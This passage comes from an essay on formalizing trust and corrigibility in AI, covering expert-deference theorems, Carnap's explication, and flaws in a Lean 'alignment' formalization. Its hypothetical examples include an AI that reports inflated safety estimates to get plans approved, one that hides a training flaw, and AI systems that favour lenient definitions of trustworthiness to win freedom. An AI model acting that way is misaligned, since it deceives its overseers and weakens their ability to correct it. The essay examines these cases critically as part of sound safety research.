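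Total trust excludes inflated reports but not self-interested decisions. Suppose you approve plans based on the AI's reports, and the AI reports 0.8 for every plan to get them approved. A report of at least 0.8 would then give you no information about the plan, so your estimate would stay at 0.5 and the reports would fail the condition.

Dorst and colleagues write that they use "deference" as a name for how your opinions should relate to an expert's, and that they are not analysing an everyday notion of it. Readers could misread the word when someone applies it to an AI that acts as well as advises.

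*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) extends the account to agents with goals of their own. The paper proves that, if such an agent is certain of its own beliefs and goals and the range of possible decisions is rich enough, you should be willing to let it make every decision for you only if it agrees with you almost completely. Once you know what the agent believes and wants, it must prefer one action to another whenever you do. The AI in the example fails this test because, after an estimate of 0.2, you prefer to reject the plan and it prefers to approve it.

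The stricter definition deals with the example, but Herrmann and colleagues expect its conditions to hold rarely in practice. They therefore also consider handing over only some decisions, which can make sense even if the agent's goals differ from yours. In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. If she decides for herself, she opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob has looked into a different box and can rule out one of the three amounts. If he shared Alice's interests and decided for her, her average would rise to 2.33. But his own payoff from opening is either 4 more than hers or 3 less, with equal probability. He therefore sometimes opens the box when she would want it shut and sometimes leaves it shut when she would want it open, and her average falls to 1.92. Alice should decide for herself in this case. If Bob's payoff always differed from hers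 by less than 1, he would make the choices she wants, and she should let him decide.

There are now three definitions that someone could reasonably label "trust": relying on an agent's estimates, letting it make every decision, and letting it make a particular kind of decision. All three are exact and have theorems about them. An AI asked to prove that a system is trustworthy could use whichever makes the proof easiest.

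### How total trust replaced its rivals

Dorst and colleagues arrived at total trust after simpler conditions had failed. The traditional condition, Reflection, is that if you learn the expert's probabilities, you adopt them. This doesn't work for experts who are unsure of their own expertise, such as the best-informed person in a room who doesn't know that she is. Suppose that either A or B is true and you give each a probability of 0.5. The expert gives A a probability of 0.9 if A is true, and gives B a probability of 0.8 if B is true. The expert is closer to the truth than you are in both cases, so you should want to use the expert's opinions. But if you learned that the expert gives A a probability of 0.9, you could work out that A is true. You would then violate Reflection, because you would be certain of A instead of adopting the 0.9.

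A popular repair is to adopt the opinions that the expert would have after learning that its opinions are the expert's. But experts who are reliably wrong can satisfy this condition. Suppose the expert gives whichever of A and B is true a probability of only 0.2. After learning that these opinions are the expert's, it could work out which one is true, so it meets the repaired condition. But if you let this expert bet for you on A or B, you would lose every time.

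In 2020 Kevin Dorst proposed a better candidate, which he called Trust. It applies the same condition as total trust, but only to the probabilities of statements, including conditional probabilities, rather than to every quantity. He conjectured that Trust was equivalent to preferring the expert's probabilities in every decision. His co-authors Brooke Husic and Branden Fitelson found a counterexample by computer.

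The example has three possibilities, to which you give probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. A bet pays 29 in the first, −3 in the second and −13 in the third. Depending on which possibility is true, the expert values the bet at 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6, and so always accepts it. By your own probabilities, it is worth 0.17 × 29 − 0.56 × 3 − 0.27 × 13 = −0.26. You satisfy Trust, but you would do better to refuse the bet than to let the expert decide. Dorst and colleagues fixed this problem by extending Trust from probabilities to all quantities.

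This is good evidence that formal work helps people find concepts. A false conjecture led to a better definition, and a proof assistant could easily check the counterexample. But the counterexample counted against Trust only because the researchers had already decided that deferring to an expert means being willing to use the expert's opinions in decisions. Someone with a different idea of deference could have accepted the same calculation and kept the old definition.

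Dorst and colleagues also proved that total trust is equivalent to several conditions that look different. One is that nobody can guarantee you a loss by offering you one bet now and another after you adopt the expert's opinions. Another is that you expect the expert's estimates to be more accurate than your own on every reasonable measure. A third is a geometric condition on how the expert's possible opinions relate to each other and to yours. Dorst and colleagues argue that people can be confident in a principle of deference only when different ways of stating it are equivalent.

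The agreement about accuracy depends on which measures count as reasonable. The standard measures in earlier work score only the probabilities of statements, and with those, expecting the expert to be more accurate is equivalent to a weaker condition than total trust. Dorst and colleagues make it equivalent to total trust by also scoring estimates of other quantities and by accepting a very wide range of measures. The equivalence fails if squared error, a popular measure, is the only one allowed. They say that the appeal of a close link between deference and accuracy is a reason to accept so many measures. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) derives a similar result with measures that score all of a person's estimates together. The choice of measures is defensible, but agreement between two definitions is weaker evidence that they capture the concept when it appears only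 after one of them has been adjusted.

### Carnap's standards

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Rudolf Carnap describing explication as the transformation of a more or less inexact concept into an exact one. Carnap discussed in 1950 how to judge the new concept, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains his four standards. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to do its job, exact, and fruitful, which in practice means that people can state general laws or theorems with it. The fourth standard, simplicity, matters only for choosing between candidates that do equally well on the other three.

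Carnap's example of explication was "fish". People once used the word for animals that live in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes whales, because the animals that remain have much more in common. The new concept differs from the old one but is more useful. Brun (2016) describes explication as re-engineering a concept for use in a theory, and says it is misleading to call the result a definition of the old concept.

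Total trust is exact, simple enough to state in one line, and fruitful enough for Herrmann and colleagues to build on. It is less similar to ordinary trust, because it leaves out loyalty. By Carnap's standards this need not be a fault, since a theory of forecasts may work better without loyalty. But while nobody was harmed when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, a person who gives an AI control of her savings because it has been proved "trustworthy" may be relying on the loyalty that the definition omits.

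In a passage that De Benedetto (2023) quotes, Carnap also wrote that the old concept cannot be stated in exact terms, and that people can only make it clearer with informal explanations and examples. If he was right, no one can write "this definition matches the ordinary concept of trust" as a formal statement, so there is nothing for an AI to prove or for Lean to check.

### Why people accept the definition of computability

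The most successful definition of this kind is that of a computable function. In the 1930s Alonzo Church, Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing each defined which functions on the natural numbers a person could calculate by following a fixed procedure. Church used a notation for building functions out of other functions. Gödel used systems of equations, developing a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, and Turing used his machines. Church, Turing and Stephen Kleene soon proved that the three definitions cover the same functions. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that these are the only functions anyone could calculate by a fixed procedure. It isn't a theorem, because "could calculate by a fixed procedure" is not a formal expression.

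The three definitions started from different ideas, so it would be surprising if they all made the same mistake. That argument did not satisfy Gödel, who thought Church's proposal inadequate when he first heard it, but Turing's work persuaded him. Turing began with a person calculating on paper, who can tell only a limited number of symbols apart, look at a limited area at once and be in a limited number of states of mind. He then argued that a machine could imitate each step the person takes. His argument gave a reason to think the definition left nothing out, which the agreement among the three definitions had not done by itself.

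The equivalent forms of total trust are less independent of one another. All of them describe an expert with probabilities and a person with payoffs, and none gives the expert payoffs of its own. The AI that approves every plan therefore satisfies all of them, and adding more equivalent conditions within the same framework would not exclude it. Nobody has yet analyzed trust the way Turing analyzed computation, by starting from what people do when they trust someone and arguing that the definition covers all of it.

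### Squeezing a concept between two definitions

The logician Georg Kreisel showed in 1967 that a partly formal argument can sometimes fix an informal concept exactly. His example was a valid argument, one whose conclusion follows from its premises whatever the non-logical words in it mean. He considered only arguments in first-order logic, the logic of "not", "and", "every" and "some". His reasoning has three steps:

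1. If a formal derivation leads from the premises to the conclusion, the argument is valid, because each rule of derivation is plainly valid.
2. If the argument is valid, no mathematical structure makes the premises true and the conclusion false, since such a structure would be a counterexample.
3. If no structure is a counterexample, a formal derivation exists. This is Gödel's completeness theorem.

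Each condition implies the next, and the last implies the first, so all three apply to the same arguments. Anyone who accepts steps 1 and 2 must accept that "valid" means the same as "derivable" here, although nobody has defined the ordinary word. Lean can check step 3, but the other two steps relate a formal condition to an informal one, and people have to accept them on reflection.

Proof assistants depend on an explication of this kind, since they use a formal definition of a correct proof. Weatherall and Wolfson argue that formal proofs match mathematicians' ordinary standards because logicians designed the formal systems to do so. They could compare those systems with a large body of proofs that everyone already accepted. Researchers who want to define trust in AI have no comparable set of agreed cases.

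The same method could in principle work for trust. Researchers would need one condition that everyone thinks a trustworthy AI must meet and another that everyone thinks is enough. If they could prove that the first implies the second, both conditions would match the concept exactly. The required condition might be total trust in the AI's estimates, and the sufficient one might be that the AI always chooses what you would choose with its information. But the AI that approves everything meets the first and not the second, so the proof is impossible, and "trustworthy" could mean anything in between. Even the required condition is disputable, because people sometimes describe as trustworthy a friend whose estimates are terrible.

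### What a proof assistant can contribute

For each way of testing a definition, a proof assistant can check one part and people have to judge the rest.

| Test | What a proof assistant can check | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | How the definition classifies a case, once someone has formalized the case | Whether that is the right answer |
| Fruitfulness | That certain theorems follow from the definition | Whether those theorems are worth having |
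| Agreement | That two definitions are equivalent | Whether they came from independent ideas |
| Squeezing | That the required condition implies the sufficient one | Whether the first is really required and the second really enough |

The entries in the middle column are useful. Without the computer's counterexample, Dorst's earlier condition might still look equivalent to his idea of deference. A checked consequence can also make people reconsider a definition, as modal collapse did for some readers of Gödel's ontological argument. But every entry in that column starts from something a person has supplied.

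### A formal definition of corrigibility

Corrigibility is another concept that researchers want to formalize before anyone has settled it. A widely used informal account from 2015, by Nate Soares and colleagues, includes letting people shut the system down, not deceiving them, and making sure that any systems it builds are corrigible too. A formal definition published for the AAAI conference in January 2026 turns much of this into mathematics. It describes an AI that can act or wait for a human's approval, where each of them may have information the other lacks. The AI has five separate scores, in strict order of priority:

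1. deferring to the human
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing its task

No gain on a lower-priority score can make up for a loss on a higher-priority one, so the AI may not lie to do its task better. The main theorem is that if the priorities are far enough apart, the AI's best policy is to behave corrigibly, however irrational the human is. Further theorems extend this to many steps and bound how much the probability of failure grows when the AI makes mistakes in learning or planning.

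The definition is exact and has led to further results. The same work proves that no such guarantee is possible if designers combine everything into a single unrestricted reward. It also gives a reason to keep the list short, because in a related model the communication needed to agree on a set of values grows, in the worst case, at least in proportion to the number of values.

It is harder to say how closely the definition matches the ordinary idea. In an online discussion, a reader asked whether "don't kill all the humans" should be on the list, since dead people can't correct an AI. The definition's author replied that the fourth score already covers this, because killing everyone would remove many ways for people to intervene or recover, and that it could also go under the second. The reader had thought fourth place was rather low for it. They had this exchange after the theorems were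 finished. Lean could check the author's answer if somebody added human deaths to the model, but a reader had to think of the question first.

Another reader doubted that strict priorities could work, because an AI that is never certain of meeting its first priority might spend all its effort on making success slightly more likely and never get to the second. The author answered that the safety scores are tests of the AI's next step, not long-term goals, and that the AI fully satisfies the first one just by waiting. The reader accepted that the formal definition works as intended.

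Suppose an AI notices a flaw in its own training and waits for instructions without mentioning it. It has deferred to the human and told no lies, but many people would want a corrigible AI to report the flaw. The definition's supporters would therefore need to show that one of the scores penalizes silence or explain why silence is acceptable.

The definition also has some support from its agreement with earlier work. Its author proves that systems that meet it also satisfy Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt's "net benefit" criterion, which is roughly that people are no worse off for using the system. The implication runs only one way, so it shows that the two ideas are compatible but not that they are the same. A squeezing argument would need a condition that everyone accepts as sufficient for corrigibility, and the questions about human survival show that this definition isn't one yet.

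### Whether AI could propose and judge definitions

If definitions are the slow part of agent foundations, AI systems might speed it up too. They can write hundreds of candidate definitions, work out what follows from each, and discard those that give the wrong answer in cases people agree about. The counterexample to Trust came from ordinary computer methods, and AI agents have since found a flaw in one of Benzmüller's own concepts. The systems that answered Kosoy's question had to invent sequences that nobody had described before.

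The philosopher Yehuda Rav made one argument against this in a 1999 essay that Weatherall and Wolfson discuss. Rav imagined an oracle that could tell mathematicians whether any statement is true. He thought it would be a disaster for mathematics, because mathematicians invent concepts and methods while they search for proofs. If AI does the searching, researchers may stop having the ideas that came from it. This is a serious concern for people who work on trust, though an AI prover, unlike Rav's oracle, produces a proof that people can study. The argument also assumes that automated provers cannot produce new ideas, which is less plausible now than it was in 1999.

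Judging definitions is harder than proposing them. Language models have learned from human writing how people use words such as "trustworthy", so a model could probably predict what most people would say about a new case and point out where a definition conflicts with their answer. But people most need help with the cases they disagree about, and predicting the majority's answer doesn't show that it is right. In Carnap's example, zoologists were right to overrule common usage, which counted whales as fish. Deciding when a definition of trust should also overrule common usage requires knowing what people want the concept for, and they may not have decided that themselves.

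AI systems may also have a stake in how "trustworthy" is defined, because the definition could affect how much freedom people give them. A system seeking more freedom could favour a lenient definition without proving anything false.

Human judges can have a stake too, since a company that wants to release an AI has reason to prefer a lenient definition. AI judges therefore don't have to be perfect to be useful, and on some definitions they may already be better than a tired expert. It is hard to find out which ones, because we have no way to check an AI's opinion about what trust is as reliably as the kernel checks its proofs.

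As with formal statements, asking AI for a case that Lean can check is more promising, and here the most useful case is the simplest one on which two definitions disagree. For total trust and the stricter condition from Herrmann and colleagues, such a case is an AI that estimates accurately and approves everything. Lean can confirm that this AI meets the first definition but not the second. A person can then decide in a few minutes whether she would call it trustworthy, without needing an opinion about either theory. If several people answered separately, before seeing what the AI that supplied the case recommends, researchers would also learn how far the concept is from being settled.

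## Whether a checked theorem tells us anything about real AI systems

Suppose everyone agreed on a definition of trust, and an AI system proved in Lean that any forecaster with certain properties meets it. To apply the theorem to a language model, someone would first have to show that the model has those properties. This is hard because a language model comes from training on huge amounts of text, not from a mathematical description. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether theory can still help.

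### Idealized learners and large models

Two commenters argued about this under *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of a September 2021 online chat with an early writer on AI risk. One wants a theory that starts from broad assumptions, such as that the world follows simple laws and that people are approximately rational. Its theorems would not mention any particular training data. Most of its conclusions would be qualitative, such as what makes it possible to fool an AI system with a carefully chosen input, but experiments could make some of them quantitative.

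In this commenter's plan, theory is the first of four stages:

1. Researchers study theoretical models.
2. They combine the theory with experimental results to get more realistic models.
3. Engineers keep track of how real systems differ from the models, and make sure that the differences are small or irrelevant.
4. They test the systems in many ways, including formal verification, in an order that keeps each test safe even if the system still has bugs.

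Results from each stage can also lead to changes in the earlier ones.

The other commenter agrees that people need to be able to state theorems about advanced AI, and thinks that mixing formal and experimental work could be very valuable. But the commenter considers it hopeless to prove that a system like MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go without knowing the rules in advance, is corrigible. The commenter also doubts that safety proofs about simpler systems can give reliable guarantees about large models, which behave in much more complex ways. One reason is that realistic assumptions, such as a description of human biases, are very hard to formalize.

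The first commenter replied that their disagreement was mostly about degree. Engineers could choose designs that are easier to prove things about, some properties hold for whole classes of designs, and a theory may not need a detailed account of human bias. An AI system could also have an untrusted part that proposes actions and a trusted part that requires a proof of safety before carrying them out.

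The critic's objection is most convincing against going straight from a theorem to a guarantee, which the four-stage plan does not do. But the plan depends heavily on its third stage, and the commenter doesn't explain how engineers would measure the difference between an idealized learner and a network with billions of parameters.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a network with a few billion parameters is far too large for current verification tools. Researchers could simplify the problem by treating the network's numbers as real numbers, but computers round. In the standard 64-bit format, 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶, so a proof that relies on x + 1 being greater than x can fail on actual hardware.

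Hatfield-Dodds also criticizes proposals to prove that an AI is safe according to a mathematical model of the world. In his view this only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model is accurate enough. He thinks the DNA check that Tegmark and Omohundro propose would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He would rather ask directly what could go wrong, although he still wants formal verification as one method among several.

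Moving a problem can be useful if it makes the problem easier to solve. It is easier to check that a computer has only one network cable than to check that the AI on it will never leak a secret. Assumptions about human biology or human values don't have this advantage.

In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding proposal for her laboratory, Kosoy writes that the laboratory's theory will "ultimately" be used to prove that alignment protocols work under clear assumptions. One candidate protocol is Physicalist Superimitation, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes as a hypothesized protocol for reliably learning a user's values and acting on them. Kosoy also hopes that part of the theory may explain how deep learning, the method behind current AI models, generalizes to new data. If it doesn't, the theory might lead to competing algorithms with strong guarantees.

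In Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explains that she did not start from deep learning because nobody had a good theory of why it works. Researchers had results for some very simple cases, such as networks with two or three layers, but could not describe mathematically what kinds of patterns larger networks learn. She hopes to add such a theory to her own once somebody finds it. She would still want a more general theory, because future AI may use different algorithms and because the theory must also cover the people whose values an AI would learn.

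### The utility theorem in Lean

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about expected utility is probably the best-known result about idealized agents. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, presents a Lean version and claims that it provides a foundation for AI alignment. The theorem is about lotteries, which assign a probability to each of a finite number of outcomes. Li's axioms for an agent's preferences are, in words:

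- **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, the agent considers at least one of them at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity.** If p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- **Continuity.** If p is better than r, and q is somewhere between them, then some mixture of p and r is better than q and another is worse.
- **Independence.** Mixing p and q with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them the agent prefers.

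The theorem is that we can then assign utilities to the outcomes so that the agent considers p at least as good as q exactly when p's expected utility is at least as high as q's. Only the zero and scale of the utilities are arbitrary, so if u is one assignment, any other has the form a·u + b, where a is positive.

Li illustrates the proof with holidays. The best outcome, Paris, has utility 1, and the worst, a remote village, has utility 0. The utility of Rome is the probability of Paris at which the agent is indifferent between going to Rome for certain and a gamble between Paris and the village. If that probability is 0.7, the agent prefers Rome to an even chance of Paris or the village, because the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5.

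The continuity axiom, as Li prints it, contains a mistake. Textbooks usually require p to be better than q and q to be better than r, but Li's version also applies when q is as good as p. If p and q are both Paris and r is the village, the axiom requires some gamble between Paris and the village to be better than Paris for certain. But Li also proves, from independence, that Paris for certain is better than any such gamble, so the agent can't prefer Paris to the village. The same argument works for any other pair, so only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries satisfies the printed axioms.

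The proof can be valid, but for that agent the theorem is useless, since giving every outcome the same utility is enough to satisfy it. Li describes this version of continuity as more precise than the classical one and reports checking that preferences based on utilities satisfy all the axioms, but the printed code checks only independence. Anyone who had tried to prove continuity for a traveller who prefers Paris to the village would have failed and probably found the mistake.

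The repair is easy, and the original theorem is not in doubt. Still, a reviewer needs to know both decision theory and Lean to notice the problem. Yanahama and Sannai warn that such mismatches may be worse in specialized fields, whose definitions are unfamiliar to experts in proof assistants.

### An aligned AI by definition

In a section called "Formal Foundations for AI Alignment", Li defines a structure named `AlignedAIPreferences`. A structure in Lean is like a form. To create an object of that type, somebody has to fill in every field, and some fields ask for a proof. This form asks for preferences that satisfy the axioms above, a record of human preferences, and a proof that the AI defers to them:

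```lean
deferencePrinciple :
  ∀ p q, (∀ r, humanPrefs p r → humanPrefs q r) → pref p q
```

Li explains this as a rule that the AI should prefer p to q if people prefer p to everything they prefer q to. The code swaps p and q. Suppose p is the village, q is Paris, and people prefer Paris. They then prefer Paris to everything they prefer the village to, so the code requires the AI to consider the village at least as good as Paris. Even with the continuity axiom repaired, an AI whose preferences were the exact opposite of people's would pass, and one that shared their preferences would fail.

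The next field is supposed to make the AI avoid catastrophes:

```lean
safetyConstraint :
  ∀ p x, isCatastrophic x → p.val x > 0 → ∃ q, pref q p
```

The condition is that for every lottery p with some chance of catastrophe, there is a lottery q that the AI considers at least as good. Every AI passes this test, because q can be p itself. If q had to be strictly better, the AI's favourite lottery could not include any chance of catastrophe, but an AI that ranked a catastrophe just below its favourite would still pass.

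The last field requires a proof that the AI maximizes expected utility, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem was supposed to establish. Because the structure also includes the faulty continuity axiom, an AI can satisfy the definition as printed only if it is indifferent between all outcomes, including catastrophes.

Correcting these mistakes would give a reasonable first attempt at a specification. It would not justify Li's claim of "machine-checked guarantees", because this part of the code proves no theorem about any AI. Lean checks only that the expressions in the definition have compatible types. Filling in the corrected definition for an actual system would show something important, but all the difficulty is in doing that.

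Another part of the code covers reward models, which learn people's preferences from examples of their choices. Li writes "we prove" that such models have complete and transitive preferences under certain conditions, but the code declares this as an axiom. One condition is that the data cover enough cases, and under the code's definition a single comparison is enough.

The axiom is also false. By default, a reward model's preferences come from its utilities, but Lean lets users override a default. A user could define a model that prefers Paris to the village and has no other preferences. This model fits a dataset containing only that comparison, so the axiom implies that it can compare any two lotteries, which it can't. Lean would accept a proof of anything from this contradiction. If the preferences always came from the utilities, the axiom would be unnecessary, because any two numbers can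 be compared and the comparisons are transitive.

A third listing is about computing utilities for stocks. A comment in it gives Apple a utility of 0.85 and Microsoft 0.72, but the function that should compute these values is a placeholder that always returns 0.

### Hypotheses that assume the conclusion

Li's code for safe exploration, which means letting an AI try new actions without causing harm, contains a lemma that a policy's preferences are complete and transitive. Its entire proof is to return a field in which the policy's author has already supplied that fact. The same thing can happen with alignment itself:

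```lean
theorem ai_defers {X : Type} (human ai : X → X → Prop)
    (same : ∀ a b, ai a b ↔ human a b) :
    ∀ a b, human a b → ai a b :=
  fun a b => (same a b).mpr
```

The hypothesis `same` is that the AI's preferences equal the human's. The conclusion is that the AI prefers whatever the human prefers. Lean accepts the proof, which uses no axioms. The theorem isn't vacuous, because an AI could in principle share somebody's preferences. The formal statement matches the English, so a reviewer who only compared the two would approve it.

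Every theorem's conclusion follows from its hypotheses, so this alone is not an objection. A theorem is useful for judging real systems if people can check its hypotheses without already knowing its conclusion. The original utility theorem meets this standard fairly well, because a few well-chosen questions can reveal circular preferences in somebody whose utilities are unknown. But to confirm `same`, people would have to compare the AI with the human on every possible choice, and then they wouldn't need the theorem.

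Suppose the author replaces `same` with a condition that developers can check: the AI agrees with people on every comparison in its training data. With 1,000 outcomes there are 499,500 possible pairs, so 10,000 comparisons leave 489,500 pairs that nobody asked about. The AI could agree with people on all 10,000 and still rank some catastrophe above everything else. The proof then fails unless the author adds a hypothesis that the AI generalizes from the training comparisons as people would want, and that hypothesis would contain much of the alignment problem. AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of the UK institute's research agenda, describes how a model can do well on the measure it was trained on but act unsafely in a different setting, for example when the inputs change or an attacker picks the worst possible prompt.

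This is easy to see once somebody writes out the hypotheses in English and asks how to check each one. For a corrected version of Li's structure, the list might look like this:

| What the definition assumes | How to look for evidence in a trained model |
|---|---|
| Its preferences are complete and transitive | Offer it many choices and look for cycles |
| Mixing in a third lottery never changes a preference | Offer pairs of choices that differ only in the third lottery |
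| It prefers whatever people clearly prefer | Compare its choices with people's, including on outcomes absent from training |
| Its favourite lottery carries no chance of catastrophe | Ask it, and hope that its answers match what it would do |

A reader who knows no Lean can see from the last two rows that the definition takes alignment as given.

Some projects already publish lists of this kind. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a paper about coding agents that improve themselves, has tables that match each result to its Lean code. Where a result depends on statistics rather than algebra, the code states the statistical part as an explicit hypothesis, and the tables mark these cases. They also list examples that satisfy the hypotheses. Mayer's code for *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* uses published comparisons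 that it doesn't prove, and it likewise states them as hypotheses.

### Evidence that could connect a theorem to a trained model

The most direct connection between a theorem and a real AI system would be a proof about the trained network itself. In 2024 researchers tried this on very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, and the computation their method required grew almost as fast as the cube of the network's width. At that rate, a network 1,000 times as wide would require nearly a billion times as much computation. Dougherty regards the work as close to a negative result and no longer expects anyone to verify large networks this way in time to matter.

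An easier way to find out whether a theorem applies to a real system is to test its hypotheses, as economists have done with people. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Both options include an 89% chance of $1 million. When that shared part is changed to an 89% chance of nothing, the choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and many of the same people now choose the $5 million gamble. This violates independence, the hypothesis that a part shared by both options doesn't affect which one a person prefers, so the von Neumann-Morgenstern utility theorem doesn't apply to them.

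Researchers can put the same questions to a language model, but its answers may not match its actions. The model will probably also violate the axioms occasionally, in which case, strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to it. A more useful theorem would allow for errors, for example by showing that an agent that rarely violates the axioms makes nearly the same choices as one that maximizes expected utility. The results on natural latents already include error terms in both their assumptions and their conclusions.

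Researchers can also test a theory's predictions. If a theory of learning implies that a model's errors fall at a certain rate as the training data grow, they can train models on different amounts of data and measure the rate. A wrong prediction would show that at least one of the theory's assumptions fails for those models. A correct prediction is weaker evidence, since other theories may predict the same rate.

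Developers can also build a system that satisfies the assumptions by design. Kosoy's predictor for the copying language is an ordinary algorithm, so the limit on its mistakes applies whenever somebody runs it. Whether the limit is useful depends on the data. The limit is proportional to the copying size times the logarithm of the text's length, and for a million letters the base-2 logarithm is about 20. Suppose for simplicity that the constant of proportionality is 1. The predictor would then make at most about 20,000 mistakes, or 2%, on a million-letter text with a copying size of 1,000. With a copying size of 100,000, the limit would be about two million mistakes, which is more than the number of letters and so rules nothing out. Measuring the copying size of real text would therefore show whether the theorem matters in practice.

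Recording such measurements next to the hypotheses they support would help. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026) describes a formal language in which AI agents can write scientific claims. Its software separates arithmetic it has certified from empirical support that later evidence could overturn. In a test on 655 inputs, switching off one of the checks let through 18 programs whose claims had incomplete support. A similar system could show which hypotheses of a theorem about trust have evidence for a particular model.

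The main Lean-checked results in agent foundations have not reached this stage. Mayer's theorem compares two ways of describing sequences, and the project on trust is about logical inductors. The theorems about open-source games come closer, because anyone can write a program that meets the definition of DupocBot exactly. A language model playing the same game doesn't decide by searching for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so those theorems don't predict what it will do.

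Trust may be one of the easier topics to start with, because developers can compare a model's forecasts with what happened. If about 80% of the plans to which it gives a 0.8 probability of being safe turn out to be safe, that supports one of the assumptions behind relying on its estimates. This evidence would come from plans whose outcomes people could observe, so developers would still need a reason to expect the same accuracy on plans too dangerous to try.
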